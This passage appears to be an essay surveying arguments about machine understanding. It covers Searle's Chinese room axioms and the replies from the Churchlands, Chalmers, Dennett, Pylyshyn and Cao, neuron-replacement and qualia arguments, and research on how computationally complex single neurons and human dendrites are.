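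Searle also argues that simulating something doesn't produce it. A computer simulation of a fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and a program that simulates a stomach can't digest a pizza. He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

Searle is right that simulating digestion doesn't digest anything, but some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives the real sum of 17 and 25, and someone who loses to a simulated chess computer has really lost. This is possible because chess requires only the right moves in the right order, whereas digestion requires food and enzymes. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or chess, so he can't settle the question by listing things like digestion.

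### The luminous room

Although they share Searle's verdict on the Chinese room, Churchland and Churchland object to his third axiom, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. Strong AI is the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, does produce meaning. Searle can't refute this by taking its falsehood as an axiom. The Churchlands say that the axiom already carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion. To show what is wrong with relying on the Chinese room to support it, they invent a parallel argument:

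1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. What is essential to light is luminance.
3. Forces alone don't amount to luminance or guarantee it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism don't amount to light or guarantee it.

Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it is pitch-black.

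Maxwell was still right. The man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves are far too long and weak for human eyes to detect. The darkness of the room shows nothing about what light is. The Churchlands think that the apparent lack of understanding in the Chinese room likewise shows nothing about what understanding is, especially since people know so little about how meaning arises.

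Searle answers that the third axiom is a logical truth. To illustrate it, he imagines that the man in the Chinese room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window treats them as stock market predictions. Searle asks whether the system now has a Chinese meaning, a chess meaning, or both. He concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own, because people could interpret them in an unlimited number of ways.

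The argument that a machine's states mean nothing because observers can reinterpret them would also apply to Searle's brain. An observer could assign chess moves to its firings while Searle was thinking about an election, and Searle would still be thinking about the election. Searle would say that his thoughts have a meaning that doesn't depend on observers. No doubt they do, but then a system's states can have meaning even if observers can reinterpret them, so reinterpretation doesn't show that the machine's states mean nothing.

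Searle has a better reply to the Churchlands' comparison with light. He argues that electromagnetic waves are physical, so physicists could discover what they do, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols are abstract and have no physical effects to discover. The Churchlands could answer that symbols in a real computer are physical too. Searle says that the comparison then works but no longer helps strong AI, which holds that the hardware is irrelevant.

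This reply doesn't refute the Churchlands' warning about intuition, since a room can look dark when it isn't. But to answer it, defenders of strong AI would have to explain how a program could have physical effects that don't depend on a particular material.

### What it takes to run a program

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) accepts Searle's first axiom, that programs are purely formal, but denies that running computers are. A program on paper does nothing, like a musical score that no one is playing. When a computer runs the program, voltages and circuits act on one another much as neurons do. Strong AI is a claim about the machines that run programs, and Searle's axiom does not cover those machines.

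Chalmers says that a physical system runs, or implements, a computation when the system's causal structure "mirrors the formal structure of the computation". This means that someone can match the system's physical states with the states the program describes, so that whenever the program has one state lead to another, the matching physical state reliably causes the other. A turnstile is a simple case. Its rules are:

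| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Locked |
| Unlocked | Push | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Unlocked |

A steel turnstile implements these rules if inserting a coin reliably withdraws its bolt, pushing through it reliably returns the bolt, and so on for every row. A wooden gate with a guard who takes coins could implement them too. The two share no material, but they have the same pattern of causes and effects, and that pattern is physically real in each. A defender of strong AI can therefore answer Searle that the program matters because it determines how the machine's parts affect one another.

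Chalmers requires a system that implements anything as complicated as a mind to have many separate parts, each with its own states, rather than a single overall state. These parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron, for example, needs a physical part corresponding to each neuron.

The Churchlands argued that neural networks escape the Chinese room argument because they don't fundamentally work by applying rules to symbols. Searle replied that an ordinary step-by-step computer can compute anything a network can, so the man in the room could too. He is right about the computation, but Block's lookup machine suggests that giving the same answers isn't enough for understanding. On Chalmers's view, two systems that give the same answers may still differ in how their parts affect one another, and so in whether they understand.

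In *On Implementing a Computation*, Chalmers divides the case for strong AI into two steps. The first is that implementing the right computation gives a system a certain causal organisation, and the second is that having that organisation gives it a mind. He thinks his definition of implementation establishes the first step, but he calls the second "trickier" and still has to show that the right causal organisation is enough for a mind.

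Chalmers asks which properties survive when everything about a system changes except its causal organisation. Flying doesn't, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep the same organisation. Digestion doesn't either, because metal parts could preserve the pattern of causes without breaking down any food, which is why a simulated stomach digests nothing. He thinks learning, perceiving and believing do survive, because they consist in the roles that states play in producing other states and behaviour. He makes an exception for anything that depends on the outside world, such as knowledge. To argue that felt experience survives too, he imagines chips gradually replacing neurons.

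If understanding consists in playing the right causal role, a faithful enough simulation would understand. If understanding requires felt experience, that conclusion depends on whether the argument about the chips succeeds. Chalmers acknowledges that how a running computer comes to mean anything is still a substantial question, but he adds that the same question arises for brains, and Searle's axioms don't answer it for either.

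A supporter of Searle could also point out that neurons in a brain act directly on their neighbours. In an ordinary computer simulating a brain, each neuron's state is a set of numbers in memory, and those numbers affect one another only when a processor fetches and changes them. Chalmers thinks the simulation still has the brain's pattern of dependence, even if a demon maintains it by shuffling slips of paper. If he is wrong and understanding requires direct connections, engineers could still build chips whose parts were connected as neurons are, so the objection would apply only to one design of computer.

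### Which causal powers matter

In his exchange with Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle says that anything else that causes consciousness must share the brain's power to cause it, and adds that he hopes this "sounds tautological, because it is". He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes don't need feathers but, like birds, must be able to overcome gravity.

Engineers know how wings produce lift, so they can tell that an aeroplane needs wings or something that does the same job, and that feathers are optional. Searle has no comparable account of the brain, because nobody can yet say which of its features are essential to consciousness and which are optional. Maynard Smith pointed this out in his reply. Searle had denied both that consciousness requires neurons and that the right arrangement of parts is enough, so Maynard Smith asked, "what does it depend on?"

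The Churchlands make the same complaint. Brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot and to harbour slow viruses, and Searle surely doesn't require an artificial mind to do either. He must mean the powers relevant to conscious intelligence, but the Churchlands ask, "which exactly are they?" They think researchers will have to find out by experiment. They mention the engineer Carver Mead, whose group built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the inner ear that detects sound). The circuits were based on a cat's eye and a barn owl's ear, responded to real light and real sound, and gave output much like the natural organs', without any of the brain's chemicals. The Churchlands say only that the chemicals weren't needed for those results, not that the artificial retina sees anything.

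Searle says that some kinds of thirst occur when a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. He takes such specificity as a sign that the chemistry matters. It does matter to how humans get thirsty, but that doesn't show that thirst requires it. A clockmaker could explain just as specifically how a spring drives a particular clock, and other clocks keep time without a spring.

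Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, tries to fill the gap for Searle. He suggests that an artificial brain would have the same mental states as a human one only if its parts interacted electrically, in a way analogous to neurons. He would therefore accept silicon chips that each did the work of a neuron, but not a program that merely described what the chips did. He admits that requiring electricity may be too strict, and that magnetic or optical interaction might be enough.

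Once Whitmer allows electricity, magnetism and light, the acceptable machines seem to have in common only how their parts affect one another. This is the causal organisation Chalmers described, and a computer can have it by running a suitable program. To exclude the computer, Whitmer would have to name a further power that neurons and optical parts have but a computer's memory and processor lack.

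Without naming the powers, Searle can still say, as Block did of the crowd, that we know brains can have minds but don't know whether computers can. This justifies doubt about whether computers can have minds, but it isn't evidence that they lack the powers. Searle comes close to admitting this when he considers whether a computer might give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He says the idea is scientifically "out of the question", but also that the Chinese room argument isn't meant to refute it.

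### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle (1990) went further than the axioms in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture he gave to the American Philosophical Association that March. He had always taken for granted that a computer really does run a program, but now thought this was a mistake.

Searle's new argument starts from the fact that a computer contains voltages, which engineers have decided to treat as 0s and 1s. Other people could build a computer from water pipes or trained pigeons and treat different things as the symbols. Searle concludes that being a symbol isn't a physical property like mass. An object is a symbol only for someone who uses or interprets it as one, just as an object is a chair only for someone who sits on it or regards it as a seat. Since computing is manipulating symbols, an object computes only relative to an observer.

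He adds that on the standard definition an observer can find computation almost anywhere. By that definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs, so calling the brain a computer would not explain how it produces a mind.

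The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument. Suppose a turnstile is locked, then unlocked, then locked again over ten minutes. Someone could call the state of a wall's molecules "locked" for the first few of those minutes, "unlocked" for the next few and "locked" for the rest, and say the wall had gone through the same steps.

Chalmers replies that the wall doesn't implement the turnstile's rules, because those rules also cover what would have happened under other conditions. If nobody had put a coin in, the turnstile would have stayed locked, but the wall's molecules would have moved just as they did. Large programs are much harder to implement by chance. A system with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the program specifies what must follow each of them. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy all these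 rules at less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. So although an observer can choose to call a voltage "1", labeling a wall's states doesn't make the wall run WordStar.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that, over a limited time, every object of the relevant kind goes through the same sequence of states as a program on one particular run. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that computation produces felt experience, because it would be strange if a machine's pain at noon depended on what the machine would have done in other circumstances. It is less awkward for the view that computation produces understanding, because understanding is at least partly an ability, and someone who answers one question in Chinese correctly but couldn't have answered any other doesn't understand Chinese.

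Searle expected a reply like Chalmers's. He grants that a stricter definition of computation that includes causal relations among a program's states could probably rule out the claim that a wall is running WordStar. He says the deeper problem remains, because a pattern of events counts as computation only if someone interprets it that way. But he also accepts that scientists might discover a pattern in his brain with the same structure as a running program. Chalmers needs only that pattern, so if the word "computation" implies an interpreter, he can drop the word and say that certain patterns of causes and effects are enough for a mind.

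Searle's lecture also makes his original contrast harder to draw. If nothing in a computer is a symbol except to its users, then "it only manipulates symbols" doesn't describe the machine itself, which is a physical mechanism like the brain. Anyone who thinks that only the brain understands must then point to a physical difference between the two and explain why it matters. Searle would have to appeal again to the brain's causal powers, which he hasn't identified.

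### Intrinsic and borrowed intentionality

Searle can still say that a brain's states are about things in their own right and a computer's are not. A shopping list is about milk only because someone wrote it and someone will read it, whereas the shopper's thought about milk doesn't need a reader. Searle calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the list's observer-relative; other philosophers call the list's intentionality derived, or borrowed. He classes a computer's states as observer-relative too. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the machine prints "4", Searle says, the figure means four to the person reading it and nothing to the machine. Whitmer thinks programmers credit their machines with understanding because they supply the meaning themselves without noticing.

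The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that human thoughts get their meaning any differently from a machine's states. He describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into a state that its owners take to mean it has received a quarter. Someone then moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight puts it into the same state. If the new owners installed it to accept that coin, the state now means that it has received the Panamanian coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The state's meaning depends on what people are using the machine for.

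Dennett then imagines someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their sleeping body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder couldn't foresee. Searle would have to say that its goals are only borrowed from the builder's. But Dennett argues that natural selection shaped people as devices for preserving genes, much as the builder made the robot to preserve a body. If the robot's intentionality is borrowed because of its origin, then human intentionality is borrowed too, from natural selection. Disqualifying only the robot on that ground would be a double standard.

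Searle's defenders can object to the word "borrowed" because natural selection, unlike the robot's builder, has no thoughts or purposes. It is just what happens when some organisms leave more descendants than others. So people don't get their intentionality from evolution the way a shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper.

This is a fair objection, but it doesn't restore the difference Searle needs. If human intentionality is intrinsic, a process that had no thoughts produced creatures that do. So a thing can have thoughts of its own even if something else produced it, and a maker with purposes isn't obviously a worse origin than a process without any. Children learn the word "Paris" from people who already mean something by it, and they come to mean Paris by it themselves.

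Searle can also appeal to his own experience. He knows that he is thinking about milk, and he doesn't need anyone to interpret him. This is a good reason to doubt that all human intentionality depends on interpreters, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine has intentionality. People also interpret what other people say without concluding that the words meant nothing to the speaker, so Searle can't show that a machine's words mean nothing to it just by pointing out that people interpret what it prints.

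## Replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts

Searle thinks that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he can't say which. His critics suggested testing whether a brain's material matters by replacing each neuron with a chip that affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. This rules out the objection that neurons do something chips don't, so if the person stops understanding, only the change of material can explain it.

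### Chips in place of brain cells

In a commentary published with Searle's 1980 paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing more and more of the cells in someone's brain with chips, each programmed to respond to its inputs just as the old cell did. Pylyshyn says the person would in all likelihood go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would eventually stop meaning anything by it. What other people took for words would be only "certain noises that circuits caused you to make".

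Pylyshyn finds this view astonishing. He asks whether the essential stuff is supposed to be groups of neurons, single neurons, protein molecules, or atoms of carbon and hydrogen. Pylyshyn says that whichever level Searle names, someone could simulate it perfectly well with "the wrong kind of stuff". He adds that the man who memorises the rules of the Chinese room has a human brain, yet Searle says the man doesn't understand Chinese. That shows only that the right material isn't enough, which Searle can accept, since nobody learns Chinese just by having a brain.

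Searle replies that Pylyshyn has misread him. He says he has no proof that chips couldn't mean anything, and that whether silicon could do what the brain does to produce intentionality is a "testable empirical claim."

But it is hard to see what the test would be. The patient will say the same things whether or not the chips have the right powers, since the chips pass on the same signals as the old cells. If her doctors ask whether she still understands them, she will say yes. Searle needs some evidence other than her words and actions, and he doesn't describe any.

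### A demon that passes on the signals

The philosopher John Haugeland left the neurons in place and replaced only the signalling. In Searle's retelling, a thin coating stops a Chinese speaker's neurons from firing, and a tiny demon stimulates them as if the firing had happened. Haugeland concludes that she will still understand Chinese, although her neurons no longer have the right causal powers and the demon, who now has them, understands only English.

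Searle agrees that she understands Chinese, but he says that her neurons still have the right powers and "just need some help from the demon". If someone had to wake Searle every morning by massaging his head, that wouldn't show that his brain was incapable of consciousness. The demon reproduces the causes of her understanding instead of merely describing them, so he reproduces the effects too.

Searle now accepts that the signals between neurons can come from a creature who knows no Chinese, so the power to produce understanding must lie in what each neuron does when a signal arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this answer. Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one at a time. Beside each dead neuron, surgeons install an artificial one that releases real neurotransmitter. Searle controls it by radio from the Chinese room, turning valves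 as his rules tell him to. With one artificial neuron, Searle is doing much the same job as the demon, so he should say that Otto still understands. Once every neuron has failed, Searle is running the whole program by following rules, and he should say that this gives Otto no understanding. The Encyclopedia asks whether Otto would notice the difference, and if so, when.

In all these cases, the new parts have to respond to one another. In *Minds and Material Composition*, Blackmon (2010) imagines a computer that makes every neuron in a brain fire on a timetable fixed in advance. The neurons fire in the same pattern as when the person was reading a sentence, but they don't affect one another. Blackmon thinks both possible outcomes would be strange. If the neurons produced the same experience, they could also produce it while scattered between Mars and Venus. If they didn't, the experience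 would return as soon as the computer let the neurons signal one another again, though no neuron had changed its behaviour.

It is easier to decide whether this brain understands the sentence. If someone interrupts with a question, the timetable continues and the reader can't answer. Haugeland's demon could cope with the question, because he responds to whatever the neurons are doing.

### What Searle thinks might happen

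Searle returned to the replacement case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that the chips might preserve the patient's mind completely, as he had already allowed in 1980, or they might fail to do the neurons' job, so that the patient slowly became paralysed. Paralysis wouldn't show that the mind had gone, since people who can't move may be fully conscious.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, quotes Searle's description of a possible outcome in which the patient's experience gradually shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

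### Fading qualia

Chalmers thinks this last outcome is very unlikely. He argues that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks), whatever the systems are made of. Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects that his account of running a program also relied on. It is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do.

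His fading qualia argument starts from the opposite assumption and tries to show that it leads somewhere implausible:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person, with the same fine-grained organisation, has no experience.
2. A series of small replacements connects the person to the copy. Each chip does the same job as the neuron before it, so behaviour stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades gradually.
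4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron can wipe out a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and thinks clearly, but is wrong about nearly everything they are experiencing.
6. That is implausible, because conscious people whose thinking is in order can generally judge their own experiences correctly.
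7. Therefore the silicon copy probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the person in step 5 Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, and a drowsy person doesn't usually insist on being wide awake.

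Searle's patient knows what is happening but can't say so, whereas Joe is mistaken. Chalmers replies that the brain has no room for this knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the person was enjoying the game, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips are producing the horror. It would be very odd if the same organisation produced the thought "Nice basketball game" in neurons and "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" in a mixture of neurons and silicon. This is a strong reply to the trapped-patient story, but Searle could give up the patient's horror and say that the experience fades without anyone noticing.

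### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out a silicon copy that has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. Chalmers has a second argument for that:

1. Suppose that the person sees red and the silicon copy sees blue.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so somewhere two neighbouring stages have noticeably different experiences.
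3. Take the person at the earlier of those two stages. Install a spare silicon circuit that does the same job as the neurons due for replacement next, with a switch between the two.
4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience, say from red to blue. Flipping it back and forth makes the colours "dance".
5. The organisation stays the same, so the person never remarks on the change or even pauses, however closely they are watching.
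6. It is extremely implausible that an experience could change so much without an attentive, rational person noticing.
7. Therefore the copy probably sees red too.

The same switch could turn a vivid experience into a faint one, so this argument also applies to a copy that supposedly has no experience. Chalmers admits some gaps. For example, a copy might see a very slightly darker red, because several unnoticeable steps could add up to that difference. He thinks both arguments show that denying experience to the copy requires accepting more than people expect, but he doesn't regard either as proof.

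### What changes if the question is about understanding

Both arguments are about consciousness. If understanding requires felt experience, they apply to understanding indirectly, because a silicon copy that felt nothing wouldn't understand anything. If understanding is an ability to explain, infer and respond correctly, the arguments are unnecessary, because the replacement preserves those abilities by design.

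A third possibility is that understanding consists of meaning something by one's words, whether or not this involves any feeling. Step 5 of the fading argument then describes someone who believes they understand a story but has partly lost its meaning. This mistake is less surprising than Joe's, because people often think they understand something when they don't. But a student's mistake, for example, shows up when the student tries to use the idea, and this one never would. If the person can still explain and work out everything they could before, it is hard to say what they have lost.

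Suppose Mei, a Chinese speaker, reads the story about the man who storms out over a burnt hamburger. Someone asks her whether he ate it, and she says no. Surgeons then replace half of her neurons with chips, and later the rest, and she gives the same answer after each operation.

- **At 0%**, everyone in this dispute agrees that Mei understands the story.
- **At 50%**, someone who thinks that only neurons can understand will say that she understands less than she seems to. Searle will say that her answer doesn't settle it, because the chips may or may not have the right causal powers. Chalmers will say that her experience of reading is probably just as it was, and that her beliefs about the man are too. Someone who regards understanding as an ability will say that nothing has changed, whatever she feels.
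- **At 100%**, the believer in neurons will say that she understands nothing. Searle will say that she understands if the chips have the brain's causal powers, but not merely because they run the right program. The other two will give the same verdict as before.

### Gradual changes and unreliable reports

Even if replacing one neuron makes no difference to Mei, replacing all of them might. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains will end up without one. If workers replace a wooden bridge with steel, plank by plank, the bridge can carry traffic throughout, but it will no longer be wooden at the end. The replacement alone doesn't show whether Mei's understanding would last, like the bridge's ability to carry traffic, or be lost, like its being made of wood.

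Chalmers doesn't make this mistake. He accepts that experience could fade by degrees, but argues that the middle stages are implausible because Joe would be so wrong about himself.

The argument therefore depends on how well people know their own experiences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that the dancing argument fails here. If the switch doesn't change the signals sent back to the front of the brain, he doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Some patients are severely mistaken about their experiences. People with blindness denial, for example, believe they are seeing things when they probably have no visual experience at all. Chalmers answers that these patients' thinking is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's.

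The replacement also makes Mei's reports poor evidence. A driver can't rely on a fuel gauge that would read "full" even if the tank were empty, and the chips guarantee that Mei will say she understands, no matter what has happened to her experience. Chalmers accepts that everyone knows in advance what a patient would report. He relies instead on the general rule that rational people judge their experiences correctly when they pay attention. Plenty of evidence supports that rule, but all of it comes from people whose brains are made of neurons.

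Chalmers's best defence of the rule starts from the fact that the molecules in a brain change all the time while its neurons go on working as before. If experience depended on such details, the colours everyone sees might already be switching back and forth without anyone noticing. A critic could answer that swapping one molecule for another is nothing like swapping a neuron for a chip. But the critic would then have to say which changes of material matter and why, and Searle couldn't do that.

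Comparing Mei to a fuel gauge also causes trouble for the critic, because her words before the operation came from the same pattern of signals. If her words are worthless as evidence after all her neurons are replaced, because the pattern would have produced them anyway, the critic has to explain why they were worth anything before. The critic can say that Mei had a brain like their own before the operation but, as with Anna and the chatbot, that only justifies being less sure afterwards that she understands.

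### Whether anything but a neuron could do a neuron's job

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anyone could carry out the replacement. Cao argues that the brain's handling of information is closely connected with its metabolism, and that many brain activities are crucial besides the on-or-off pulses that philosophers tend to picture as a neuron's output. A chip could easily copy such pulses, but it would also have to change internally as a neuron does, because those changes affect how the neuron responds later, and it would have to do everything at the right speed. Perhaps only something very like a neuron could do all this.

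Cao illustrates the point with colour. A brain's greyish-pink hue does nothing for its owner, yet a working green brain may be impossible. Being green wouldn't itself stop a brain from working, but plausibly no set of green-looking materials could do everything a brain's materials do. A chip that simulated a neuron's chemistry might fail for a similar reason. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and a brain contains a vast number of proteins.

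The forum post *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* also rejects the replacement argument. Its writer used to treat the argument as a main reason for caring about digital consciousness, and thinks many people still do, including at the AI company Anthropic. The post quotes the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who calls the usual picture of neurons as simple switches "cartoon neurons".

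Chalmers expected part of this objection. He thinks practical obstacles, such as a lack of room for the chips, don't affect the principle. If silicon couldn't do what neurons do, a silicon brain with the same organisation would be impossible, and his principle wouldn't apply to it. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle is therefore consistent with a world in which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials can be conscious. Cao agrees that her objection doesn't contradict the principle. She would accept the description of Mei at 0% but doubt that surgeons could produce the other two stages.

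If Cao is right, the replacement argument gives very little support to the claim that machines can understand. But her objection doesn't support the view that silicon is the wrong material whatever it does. In her account, chips fail as replacements because they can't do what neurons do. Someone who thinks chips would fail even if they did the same things still has to explain why.

Cao's objection does not show that understanding requires everything a neuron does. Her doubts are mainly about copying the whole range of states that make up ordinary mental life. She is open-minded, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter to them. Understanding a story may be too broad to count as one of these abilities. A critic who uses Cao's objection against a machine that seems to understand a story would still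 have to say which of the missing neural activities are needed to understand it.

### Which machines the argument covers

If Chalmers's arguments are sound, they apply to much more than chips. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records until one person does all the work. The result is a Chinese room that exactly copies a brain's organisation. Chalmers concludes that the whole system would have experiences, although the person running it wouldn't share them. The same would be true of the water pipes that Searle described in answer to the brain simulator reply, if they preserved the organisation of a Chinese speaker's brain.

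Even if every step of this argument is correct, it can't show that today's language models understand the story, because nobody built them by copying a particular brain part by part. A chatbot can give the same answer as Mei without being organised anything like her brain.

The replacement argument could still refute the claim that a model doesn't understand because it runs on silicon. A critic who objects to how the model is organised can accept everything Chalmers says, but needs an account of which kinds of organisation produce understanding. Chalmers says that his principle doesn't provide such an account even for experience.

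## Whether real neurons do more than add up signals

The mirror argument begins with the premise that each neuron in a brain only adds up signals, which is false if taken literally. As early as 1950, Turing wrote that chemical events in the nervous system matter at least as much as electrical ones. He also answered the argument that machines can't imitate brains because nerves don't work in separate steps.

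### Smooth changes and sudden jumps

Turing calls a digital computer a discrete-state machine because it jumps from one definite state to another, like a light switch. The nervous system changes smoothly. Turing says a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. A critic might conclude that no digital computer could mimic a nervous system.

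Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that doesn't work in separate steps. Suppose someone asks it for the value of pi, which is about 3.1416. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will answer, but it can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random. For example, it might give 3.14 55% of the time, 3.15 19% of the time, 3.13 15% of the time, and 3.12 or 3.16 the rest of the time. An interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

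This reply is about the imitation game, so it shows only that smoothness needn't affect what an interrogator sees. But it also makes it unlikely that understanding requires smoothness. Someone who reads about the man and the burnt hamburger might say "he left it" on Monday and "he didn't touch it" on Tuesday, and both answers show that they followed the story. A computer that could only approximate this reader's brain might choose different words, but that wouldn't show it had missed the point.

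### How many artificial units it takes to imitate a neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much a neuron differs from a unit that simply adds up its inputs. Nobody can record everything that goes into and comes out of a living neuron, so they used a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They sent the model neuron random patterns of signals and recorded whether it fired in each millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks on the same signals to find one that could accurately predict the firing.

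A textbook neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. One artificial unit was enough to imitate it, but imitating the realistic neuron took a network with seven layers, each feeding the next.

The researchers then removed one type of receptor from the realistic neuron. Receptors are molecules that respond to chemical signals from other neurons. NMDA receptors, the type they removed, respond more strongly when the voltage around them is already high, so the effect of one signal depends on what its neighbours are doing. An artificial unit gives each input a fixed weight and can't do this. Without the NMDA receptors, a network with a single layer did just as well. In the results below, 0.5 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect prediction:

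| Model neuron | Network that imitated it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook neuron | 1 unit | 0.997 |
| Realistic neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Realistic neuron | 7 layers with 128 channels each | 0.991 |

The 2021 version in the journal *Neuron*, under the same title, gives five to eight layers for the realistic neuron. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units, and Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

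Beniaguev and colleagues describe the figure of 1,000 as an upper bound, since their training may have missed a smaller network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a later model that matched the same kind of simulated cell with a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions, by using components that more closely resemble a neuron's. London also told Quanta Magazine that the link between a network's layers and its complexity isn't obvious, and that one extremely wide layer might eventually do the same job.

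The right number is more than one, and other evidence suggests that the figure above may be too low for people. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to *Quanta* that the experiment compares one model with another, and that a real neuron may do things the simulated one doesn't. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, also report that networks of a given depth imitate simulated human neurons less accurately than simulated rat neurons.

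### A dendrite that responds less to more

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites in living human tissue outside the body. Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Neurons usually fire at full strength or not at all, but the researchers found electrical spikes in these dendrites that were largest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger.

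A dendrite like this could compute a function called exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on:

| Input X | Input Y | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A standard artificial unit, which gives a positive output only when its weighted total is above 0, can't produce this table:

1. When both inputs are off, the total is just the bias, so the bias must be 0 or less.
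2. When only X is on, the total must be above 0, so X's weight must more than cancel the bias.
3. When only Y is on, the same is true of Y's weight.
4. When both are on, the total must be 0 or less. But either weight is enough to cancel the bias without the other's help, so both together push the total above 0.

No choice of weights lets a unit that only adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold compute exclusive-or, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* explains that the first artificial networks couldn't compute it for this reason, so researchers had to add layers. A single human dendrite could compute it because either input alone would bring it to the threshold and cause a large spike, while both together would overshoot the threshold and cause a small one.

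Gidon and colleagues observed the dendrite's odd response, but they used a simplified model to predict that it could compute exclusive-or. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, say that the model shows what such dendrites can do "in principle", and that finding out how brains use them will ultimately require recordings from living people. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human neurons and found that the exclusive-or computation worked when signals arrived at scattered times but broke down when they all arrived at once.

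Even if living brains use this trick, three ordinary units can produce the same result. Each unit turns negative totals into 0, as in the example at the start. The first unit adds X and Y. The second adds X and Y and subtracts 1. The third subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's. With one input on, the first two units give 1 and 0, so the third gives 1. With both on, they give 2 and 1, so the third gives 0.

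The dendrite also does something quite like adding, since it responds to the combined strength of its inputs. But its response rises and then falls as that strength increases. An artificial unit with a function of that shape could compute exclusive-or by itself.

### Chemicals, timing and housekeeping

Some differences between neurons and artificial units have little to do with the number of units. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses several in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes and so isn't confined to the connections between cells. Dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas of the brain. Cao relied on facts like these when she doubted that chips could replace neurons.

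A neuron's response depends on when signals reach it, while a program gives the same result however long each step takes, provided the steps come in the right order. Brains also grow new connections and alter old ones as they work. Training changes an artificial network's weights, but it usually ends before people start using the network.

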